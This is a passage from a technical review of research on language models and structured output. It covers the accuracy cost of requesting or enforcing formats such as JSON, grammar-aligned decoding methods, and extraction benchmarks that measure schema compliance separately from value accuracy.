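Models released since these tests can handle more depth but still have limits. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and logical rules. Most models lost accuracy sharply after a reasoning depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate until about 12 and was near chance at 22, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until 16 and declined at 20 to 22. These results are only indirect evidence of how the models would do on RoboGrid, because following a chain of deductions is a different task from writing nested code.

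Newer models still fall back on familiar commands. In *Narcissus*, Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) gave models a grammar and input-output examples, then asked for a program that fitted both. On text-editing tasks, even strong models used common functions such as `substring` and `split` that the grammar didn't include. Three rounds of feedback, with the failed programs and their errors, helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash solve only three more tasks.

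But grammar errors weren't always the main obstacle. On 100 visual puzzles with a grammar of 320 rules, the models' programs solved 15% when programs that broke the grammar counted and 13% when they didn't.

Coding agents, which run and revise their programs, can do much better. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave leading models 80 short problems that the models could solve perfectly in Python or JavaScript. In deliberately odd languages such as Brainfuck, which is written using only eight punctuation marks, the models solved at most 11%. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave agents an interpreter, unlimited test runs and three submissions per problem. Averaged over four of these languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. These languages are rare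 rather than new, so the models may have seen some examples in training.

The best agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the odd language rather than writing it directly. This let them use named variables and reusable functions instead of keeping track of thousands of symbols. When the researchers banned this approach on Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27.

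Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without a written description of the method. It solved 64 when given a small library of Python helper functions for generating the code. A company with its own in-house language may therefore get more from giving a model tools that build valid code than from explaining the grammar in more detail.

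## How requesting a format affects reasoning and writing

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format requirements often lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. Faults in the experiments caused some of the largest losses it reported, but better-controlled tests have since found smaller losses in many models. These losses come mostly from the request in the prompt rather than from constrained decoding, and they mostly disappear if the model works out its answer before it starts formatting.

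### The 2024 experiments

Tam and colleagues compared free-form answers with three ways of getting a format:

- **Request:** the prompt asks for JSON, XML or YAML with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.
- **JSON mode:** a setting in the provider's software ensures that the reply is valid JSON.
- **Two steps:** the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer.

Besides the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they used a task called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names ("Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN), and one called Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. They tried nine combinations of wording for each format and averaged the results. These are some of the scores:

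| Model | Task | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

The scores near zero have a simple cause. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 reply on Last Letter put the answer before the reasoning:

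```
{"answer": "...", "reason": "The last letters are ..."}
```

A model writes from left to right, so when the answer came first in the output, it had to answer before working anything out. JSON mode did not prevent this. According to OpenAI, both JSON mode and its newer Structured Outputs feature produce valid JSON, but only Structured Outputs makes the reply follow a schema.

Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found that Google's Python software for Gemini sorted the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". Castillo renamed the "answer" field "solution", so that it came after "reasoning", and improved the prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on Last Letter then rose from 0.7% to 81.3%.

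Parsing errors explain most of another large loss. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, and about 60% of its JSON replies had parsing errors. If those replies would otherwise have been right as often as its free-form answers, the errors account for about 52 of the 63 lost points. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall. That is true for GPT-3.5, which lost 27 points on the same problems even though nearly all of its replies could be parsed.

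Requiring a format often improved accuracy on classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diagnoses for a patient, it was right 41.6% of the time when answering in free form, 60.3% when the prompt requested JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format kept the model to the permitted answers.

### Objections to the prompts and the parsing

The main rebuttal is Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt works for .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software, so he had an interest in the outcome. But two of his objections are easy to check in the recorded data.

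Tam and colleagues gave different instructions in their free-form and JSON prompts. One prompt they used in JSON mode told Llama 3 8B only "You must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON, identify the tool or give a schema.

The other objection concerns how they read the answers. Instead of a regex, they had Claude 3 Haiku find the final answer in each reply. On one set of free-form Last Letter replies, a strict regex for the wording in the prompt gave a score of 35%, while Claude's reading gave 57%. Replies such as "The answer is e-S-S-E" made up the difference. Most software can't call a second model to interpret each reply, so the free-form scores were higher than a simple program could have achieved. (Kurt's own, looser regexes gave 61%, but he wrote them after seeing which replies the strict one had missed.)

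Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

| Task | Without constrained decoding | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

He concludes that structured generation improves performance. The evidence for this is thin, since Last Letter has only 150 questions and a four-point difference is about six of them. The 73% on Last Letter comes from replies that were already in JSON because the prompt requested it, so that row shows what constrained decoding adds to a request for JSON, but not how much the request itself lowers accuracy.

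Castillo's rerun on Gemini 1.5 Flash included free-form answers. With the fields in the right order, requesting JSON in the prompt did about as well as free form, with each ahead in three of six comparisons. Supplying the schema through the software's settings, which appears to turn on constrained decoding, scored lower than free form in five of six. Most of these gaps were small, but on Shuffled Objects this method scored 86.2% and free form scored 97.2%.

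Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested only the effect of requesting a format. They converted the same prompt template between plain text, JSON, XML and YAML, and gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance levels. At the usual 5% level, two of the 24 showed an effect, and chance would produce about one. JSON lowered GPT-4o's score on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised its score on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. The tests can't rule out losses of a few points for GPT-4o, but they rule out anything like the collapses in scores reported in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

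### Separating the request from the constraint

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues varied the format request and the constraint separately. They tested six models with downloadable weights, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four available only through their developers' servers. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents. The reasoning tests were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The writing test was WritingBench, which has 500 tasks.

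For each question, the prompt either requested no format or described one through its grammar, some worked examples or both. The researchers then generated formatted replies with and without constrained decoding. They define the cost of a format as

format tax = free-form performance − performance with the format.

A positive tax means the format made the answers worse. A correct answer counted even if its format was invalid, so broken brackets didn't count as bad reasoning. On the mathematics problems, the average tax was 10.1 points when answers were scored by an automatic comparison but 6.6 when scored by a model judge, which missed fewer correct answers.

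These are the averages for the six open-weight models on the three reasoning tests:

| Condition | Valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting the format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Enforcing it with constrained decoding greatly improved compliance but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Compliance didn't reach 100%, presumably because some replies hit the length limit before they were complete.

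Significance tests support the same conclusion. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those 39, the effect appeared when the prompt requested the format without any enforcement. Only three showed a loss from constrained decoding alone. These counts somewhat exaggerate the difference between requesting and enforcing a format, because smaller effects are harder to detect.

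The averages also hide some large effects of constrained decoding. For mathematics in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without it and 11.0 with it. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points without it and 22.8 with it. For mathematics in LaTeX, by contrast, Nemotron 3 Nano lost 24.7 points when the prompt only requested the format and 4.2 when the decoder enforced it.

The order of the fields can't explain these losses, because the formats put the reasoning before the answer. A poor description of the format wasn't the problem either, since most of the loss remained when the models were shown the grammar, worked examples or both.

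Reply length is a better clue. In 71% of cases, the formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one, by a median of 162 tokens across all pairs. Models trained against a checker also tended to write less. Among the paired replies, answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer, and least likely when the length stayed about the same. The models may have skipped steps they would otherwise have written out, although a hard question could also affect both the length and the answer.

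About 24% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong when the prompt requested a format. Average accuracy fell by only four points, so the models must also have correctly answered many questions that they had got wrong in free form. Many of these changes are probably ordinary variation between attempts.

### Losses in writing

Lee and colleagues asked models to do the writing tasks in LaTeX, without constrained decoding, and had GPT-5.2 rate the results. The table shows the free-form score out of 100 for four of the models, followed by the change in points:

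| Model | Free-form | LaTeX | LaTeX, markup removed before rating | Free-form first, then LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 61.7 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | −6.8 | −7.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | −13.7 | −10.1 | −6.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 32.4 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −4.2 |

The third column of scores tests whether the judge gave lower ratings only because of the LaTeX commands. Removing the markup recovered about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's loss but made little difference to the other three, so most of the decline was in the writing itself. The ratings still come from a single model, and people might not notice a difference of five points.

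### Answering first and formatting afterwards

The last column shows the most reliable remedy, which Tam and colleagues had also tried. The model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention the format, and a second prompt asks it to convert the answer. In 42 of 72 combinations on the reasoning tests, this was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format, and in two it was significantly less accurate. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost 11 points on the logic puzzles when it answered in the format and none when it formatted afterwards. The method needs two calls to the model and roughly twice as many tokens.

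The two-step scores were slightly above the free-form scores in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, which is odd because changing the format of an answer shouldn't make it more accurate. The second step may have let the model finish or correct its answer, or put the answer where the scoring program could find it. If free-form scoring missed some correct answers, the true format tax is a little higher than the measured one.

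Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its visible reply also raised accuracy on the reasoning tests significantly in 43 of the 72 combinations, but it lowered accuracy in 11. It didn't help with writing. Asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered its writing score by 8.4 points with the scratchpad and 6.8 without.

### Models that lose little or nothing

Three of the four closed models in *The Format Tax* scored higher on average on the reasoning tests when the prompt requested a format and nothing enforced it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. The largest gains were on the logic puzzles, where a separate field for reasoning seems to have made the models work through the clues more carefully. Lee and colleagues conclude that structured output does not inherently reduce performance, since some models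 avoid the loss. They can't tell whether the developers trained for this or whether it came with general improvements.

Constrained decoding in JSON didn't hurt these three models on average either, but GPT-5.4-nano did very badly with it in other formats. These are its changes on the mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| | JSON | XML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format requested | −0.5 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
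| Format requested and enforced | +2.2 | −59.4 | −8.9 | −28.7 |

With constrained decoding in XML or LaTeX, GPT-5.4-nano stopped doing the calculations and wrote placeholders, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and constraint, it scored 29.5% and GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, so the task was manageable. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for constrained decoding in JSON and that this training didn't carry over to the other formats. The services for the other two models offered constrained decoding only in JSON, so it is unknown whether those models would have had the same problem.

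Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that strong models seem immune only because the tests are too easy for them. Fan gave models the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems and a long JSON schema, with fields for known values, the approach, each step, a check of each step and the answer. Nothing enforced the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, now lost 36 points. But a limit on the length of its replies caused most of that loss:

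| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Correct | Replies cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON | 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON | 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON | 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

GPT-4o mini's score also fell, from 62.3% to 34.3%, but none of its replies reached the limit. When Fan asked for the same detailed steps in ordinary prose, the model scored 53.7%, so the longer instructions account for less than a third of the fall.

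Simpler schemas lower scores much less. With one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o mini 58.3%, about the same as in free form. But GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema had only an answer field, because it had nowhere to reason.

The evidence about more capable models is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the long schema and 89.3% in free form, which suggests that the schema did not hurt its performance. But when Fan later repeated the long-schema test, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but it is now unclear whether the long schema affects Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but this difference of seven problems could be due to chance.

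### How masking distorts what a model would write

The mask used in constrained decoding depends only on whether the format allows a token next, and doesn't account for how likely the model was to write valid output after that token.

Suppose a model must label an invoice either "Paid" or "Not due", and each word is one token. Without the mask, the model would write "Not sure" 60% of the time, "Paid" 30% and "Not due" 10%, so its first word would be "Not" 70% of the time. The mask allows "Not" because a valid label begins with it, but then blocks "sure", so the model has to continue with "due".

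| Label | Without a constraint | With masking | Valid labels only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Paid | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Not due | 10% | 70% | 25% |

The model considers "Paid" three times as likely as "Not due", but masking makes "Not due" the usual result.

Grammar-aligned decoding aims at the last column. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives to a complete text x, and let V(x) be 1 if x satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The target is

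P*(x) = P(x)·V(x) / Σ P(y)·V(y),

where the sum runs over all complete texts y. This resembles the formula for masking, except that it rescales whole texts instead of single tokens. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) contains a proof that masking samples from a different distribution.

A decoder could reach the target one token at a time by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would produce a valid text. In the example, that chance is 1 after "Paid" and 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, after "Not". The products are 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, which rescale to 75% and 25%.

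*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the grammar accepts either 00000 or any string that starts with 1. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros can follow it, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

For a real model and grammar, nobody can calculate the chance of a valid continuation exactly, because there are too many continuations. An alternative is to generate complete texts without a constraint and discard the invalid ones. If the tries are independent, this retry loop samples exactly from the target distribution, but it can take a very long time when valid texts are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a faster method called ASAp, which records the beginnings that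 led to invalid texts and makes them less likely in later samples.

Özgü and colleagues estimate in advance the chance that a text will be valid. They generate 1,000 unconstrained texts for a grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the next token and the current position in the grammar. In their tests, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 25% longer. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.

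These methods can reduce the format tax only to a limited extent. The probabilities P(x) come from a model that has already read the format request, so even perfect grammar-aligned decoding would keep any loss the request causes. The target also keeps the model's relative probabilities among valid texts, including where they favor mistakes.

Another approach trains the model for the constraint. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward computed by a frozen model. The reward measures how likely the output is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. The reconstruction term discourages valid but empty outputs, which a reward for validity alone can encourage. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training raised the score of ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points without slowing decoding.

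### Constraining only the end of the reply

A model can also reason freely and format its answer within one reply. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, call their version In-Writing. It works like this:

1. The model reasons in ordinary text, with no constraint.
2. The software waits for a trigger, which is either an opening brace or the token with which the model would normally end its reply.
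3. Constrained decoding starts, and the model writes a short JSON object with its final answer.

In one example, Llama 3 8B had to work out who was dancing with Bob after several swaps and choose from five names labelled A to E. Its reasoning ended with "Helga!" but didn't include a letter. The constrained part of the output then added the letter: `{"final_answer": "A"}`.

If an opening brace is used as a trigger, it can cut the reasoning short, because braces also occur in the middle of reasoning, for instance in the LaTeX fraction `\frac{1}{2}`. Using only the end-of-reply token as the trigger almost eliminated this problem.

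On GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues report 77.9% for Llama 3 8B with In-Writing, 74.7% with the two-step method and 48.9% with ordinary constrained decoding. The constrained decoding figure is doubtful, because all six scores with that label for the two older models in their main table are identical, including the margins of error, to scores that Tam and colleagues reported for JSON requested in the prompt. Tam and colleagues reported 65.4% for Llama in JSON mode, so In-Writing's advantage over a real constraint may be closer to 13 points than to 29. In-Writing's lead over the two-step method is small in most of these tests, but it needs only one call to the model.

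Fan's results also favour reasoning first. When the prompt told GPT-4o mini to think in ordinary language before writing the long JSON object, its score rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, close to its 59.6% in free form. Under forced function calling, which makes the model reply with the inputs to a function, GPT-4o mini wrote no reasoning before the inputs and solved only 10% of the problems.

### Which schemas the tools can enforce

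Even a short constrained ending depends on software that can enforce the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six constrained decoding tools on schemas collected from various sources, and finds that they differ in which features of JSON Schema they handle. It uses three measures:

- **Declared coverage:** the share of schemas that the tool accepts without an error.
- **Empirical coverage:** the share for which its outputs turn out to be valid.
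- **Compliance rate:** empirical coverage divided by declared coverage.

If a tool accepts 80 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 60 of those 80, its declared coverage is 80%, its empirical coverage is 60% and its compliance rate is 75%. A low compliance rate is more dangerous than low declared coverage because a tool that rejects a schema alerts the developer. A tool that accepts the invoice schema but ignores its `pattern` could return INV-427 without warning. Developers therefore need to validate the output separately unless they know that their tool enforces every rule in the schema.

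## Valid structure with wrong values

A reply can satisfy every rule in a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) measured schema compliance and value accuracy separately for 21 models. Most replies fitted the schema, but the highest value accuracy any model reached was 83.0% on short encyclopedia passages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Some of the errors are harmless differences in wording.

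### Items and gold answers

The benchmark has three sources:

| Source | Items | Average length | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 919 tokens | Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA |
| Image | 209 | 527 tokens | Pages from PDFs, including tables and old scans |
| Audio | 115 | 7,373 tokens | Meetings with three to five speakers |

Singh and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the pages and meetings instead of images and audio, to test extraction without also testing vision or speech recognition. A low audio score therefore can't come from a model's speech recognition errors.

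Each item has a passage, a question, a schema and a gold answer, which the scoring program treats as correct. For the text items, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted schemas and gold answers, and a person accepted or edited the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated the items, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings. People reviewed every image and audio item. In samples of the text items, about 3% still had errors. The researchers corrected these, but some of the unsampled items probably have errors too.

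Two of the ranked models may have an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the gold answers, and the scoring rewards identical wording. Interfaze-Beta belongs to the company that made the benchmark.

### How the program scores a reply

1. It checks that the reply is valid JSON and fits the schema. If not, every value in the reply scores zero.
2. It gives each value a path. For example, `directors.0.name` is the name of the first director, because the count starts at 0.
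3. It compares each gold value with the reply's value at the same path. Only an exact match counts.

Value accuracy is the share of gold values that the reply matches. In Singh and colleagues' worked example, the gold answer is:

```
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American",
 "is_alive": false}
```

The model in the example wrote "United States" as the nationality. The table compares this reply with three other possible ones:

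| Reply | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Wholly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the gold answer | yes | 3/3 | yes |
| Nationality is "Italian" | yes | 2/3 | no |
| Nationality is "United States" | yes | 2/3 | no |
| `is_alive` is the text "false" | no | 0 | no |

The second and third replies get the same score, although the second is wrong about Ashby and the third only words the answer differently. The last reply has the right content but scores zero.

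Some of the models' errors are hard to spot. One meeting transcript gave the age range of a product's target market as "15 to 35 years", but a model wrote "25 to 35", which also fits the schema.

A further rule lowers the score when the reply's paths differ from the gold answer's. The program calculates

F = 2 × shared paths / (paths in the reply + paths in the gold answer).

For text items, value accuracy becomes zero if F is below 0.95. As the formula is written, leaving out one list item is enough to reduce it to zero when the gold answer has ten or fewer values. This probably affected only a few percent of text replies, since the average overlap was above 0.99 for GPT-5.4. For the other two sources, the program applies a much milder penalty, multiplying the score by (F/0.9)² when F is below 0.9.

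### Schema compliance beside value accuracy

For each source, the table shows the leading model, the weakest (always GPT-OSS-20B) and one other. The last column shows accuracy among valid replies, which is value accuracy divided by the share of valid replies, because invalid replies score zero.

| Source and model | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Gap (points) | Value accuracy, valid replies |
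|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 14.2 | 85.4% |
| Text: GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 17.4 | 82.6% |
| Text: GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 16.5 | 80.8% |
| Image: Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 32.3 | 67.5% |
| Image: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 55.9% | 22.7 | 71.1% |
| Image: GPT-OSS-20B | 74.6% | 42.7% | 31.9 | 57.2% |
| Audio: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 62.3 | 27.6% |
| Audio: GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 18.0% | 68.9 | 20.7% |
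| Audio: GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9% | 8.8% | 45.1 | 16.3% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that schema compliance is not the bottleneck. That is right for audio, where even valid replies matched few of the gold values. But compliance explains much of the ranking elsewhere. On text, GPT-OSS-20B trailed GPT-5.4 by 13.2 points overall and by only 1.8 among valid replies. On images, Gemma 4 31B led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 11.3 points, but Gemini was more accurate when its replies were valid. (Gemini may have produced valid replies mainly for the easier items, so this doesn't prove that it reads documents better.)

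Enforcing the schema with constrained decoding did little to make the values more accurate. In a test of three models on the audio items, constrained decoding raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance from 86.0% to 95.6% and its value accuracy from 23.7% to 27.0%. Among valid replies, accuracy rose only from 27.6% to 28.2%.

Later models have narrowed the gap only slightly. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first on text with 84.5%, while the best image and audio scores remain those in the table. Across all three sources, Claude Opus 4.7's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time and had 78.7% of the values right. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use. The leaderboard doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

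### Differences in wording and order

Exact match, like RoboGrid's test for identical structure, can reject an answer that means the same thing as the gold answer. One model's answer counted as wrong because it had "First of December" where the gold answer had "December 1st", and another's because it left the prefix "ISBN:" off a book number.

Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. Like BLEU and ROUGE, this score can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. By their formula, the wrong age range "25 to 35" scores 0.57, while the correct date "First of December" scores 0.40.

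Wording probably matters most for audio, where the answers include tasks and decisions that people can describe in many ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash's softer score on audio was 46.4%, nearly twice its value accuracy, so many of its "wrong" values contained some of the right words. Nobody has counted how many of those values were acceptable.

The order of a list can matter even more when a program compares items by position. Suppose the gold answer lists the overdue invoices INV-0427, INV-0431 and INV-0440, and a model misses the first one. The program compares the model's INV-0431 with INV-0427 and its INV-0440 with INV-0431, so the model gets none of the three right, although it found two of them.

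Ignoring position altogether would hide real errors, however, such as a student listed in the wrong class with the correct name and grade. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of records to arrange in nested JSON, for example by putting students into the right classes. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, and it arranged just one of 24 lists perfectly. When they sorted the input into the order of the output and had the model write each record with its full path, Gemma arranged all 24 lists in a new set correctly.

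### What the 4.6% measures

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) sets a scoring rule for each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount can differ by a small margin, and a model judge decides whether two names mean the same thing. The judge also pairs up list items before the comparison, so their order doesn't matter.

The benchmark has 35 PDF documents, five schemas and 12,867 gold values written by people. It tested six models from late 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Singh and colleagues cite its result as a "4.6% field-level pass rate", which sounds as if the models got more than 95% of the values wrong.

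The original figure is 844 passes out of 18,516 field evaluations, which cover six models on the 3,086 fields in 35 documents. Each field counts once per document and model, even if it holds a list of 100 citations, so the denominator isn't based on the 12,867 gold values. If a reply is invalid or missing, all of its fields count as failures.

| Documents | Fields per document | Valid replies | Fields passed |
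|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 40 of 60 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 14 of 36 | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 26 of 42 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 27 of 30 | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The financial reports make up 84% of the field evaluations, and no model returned valid JSON for any of them. The pass rate is 28.0% without these reports, and would be about 25% if they were included but every document counted equally. The overall pass rate of 4.6% therefore mainly reflects how often models failed to return one very large JSON object.

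Ferguson and colleagues also report 72.9% accuracy among valid replies, which is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. The 107 valid replies cover 1,874 schema fields, and 844 passes out of 1,874 is 45%. The 72.9% figure must use a different denominator.

Some failures had little to do with extraction. Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, which accounts for 20 of the 103 invalid or missing replies. Another 31 replies had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids. Of these, 20 were for financial reports, so 7,380 fields, or 40% of all field evaluations, were scored as zero because of stray commas, and it is unknown how many of them were correct.

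The providers' settings for enforcing a schema lowered the number of valid replies from 107 to 77. All of these settings rejected the résumé schema, although models had often produced output that validated against it when it was only in the prompt.

(A separate benchmark by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), also called *ExtractBench*, has 370 documents and different scoring rules, so scores on the two can't be compared.)

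### Correct content in invalid replies

Other benchmarks have measured how many correct answers a format check can reject. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment, only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies were readable as JSON. A regex found a verdict in every reply, and 611 (70.1%) were correct. A score that requires valid JSON can't exceed 34.2% for the same replies.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar case with Gemini 3 Flash on 114 items about the contents of scenes. At first, the program could read 20.8% of the replies, and the average content score was 0.168. After the researchers fixed how their software generated and routed the output, the program could read 99.3%, and the average rose to 0.788. If unreadable replies scored zero, the average among readable replies was about 0.8 both times, so the nearly fivefold rise came from making more replies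 readable, not from better answers.

The choice of software library can also have a large effect on pass rates, so a low rate can reflect the library as much as the model. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on business tasks through six Python set-ups. Overall, 68.4% of the outputs fitted the schema, but three of the set-ups came close to 100%.

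Anyone testing what a model understood should therefore also try to recover the content of invalid replies, even if the software that normally receives those replies would reject them.

### Fields and whole objects

An average over fields doesn't show how many objects are completely right. Suppose two models each fill in ten invoices with ten fields, and each gets ten of the 100 fields wrong:

| | Where the errors are | Fields right | Invoices wholly right |
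|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | One in every invoice | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | All in one invoice | 90% | 90% |

Someone would have to correct every invoice from model A but only one from model B. In general, if each object has n fields and the share of correct fields is a, the share of fully correct objects can range from max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)) to a. With ten fields and 90% accuracy, that range is 0% to 90%.

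On the text items of the Structured Output Benchmark, GPT-5.4 got 82.5% of the values right but only 48.6% of the objects entirely right. No model got more than 13.0% of the objects entirely right on images, or more than 0.9% on audio.

Newer systems show the same gap on harder documents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, gave coding agents and commercial extraction services 100 synthetic documents designed to be difficult. The field score below combines how many expected values a system found with how many of its values were right:

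| Agent | Average field score | Documents wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8% | 13% |
| Gemini CLI Argon | 61.8% | 40% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's field score was 14 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini got three times as many documents completely right. On one group of documents, a service run by the benchmark's makers had a field score of 99.7% but got only 36.4% of the documents completely right. Those documents averaged about 5,500 values each, so an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 17 errors per document.

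Neither measure shows how serious an error is. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had models turn restaurant requests into orders that software could carry out. With the schema enforced, every order from the four models was valid, but the share that was wholly correct ranged from 81.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 2.0% for Gemma 2 2B. Some errors were as minor as a missing default size, but others could hurt someone, as when Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

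*The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that retries don't fix answers that are valid but wrong. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules before carrying it out. This would catch the burger with pineapple that Qwen3-30B accepted, since pineapple wasn't on the menu, but it would miss the same model's mistake with "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado". Qwen ordered avocado in both bowls, which the menu and safety rules allow but the customer didn't request.
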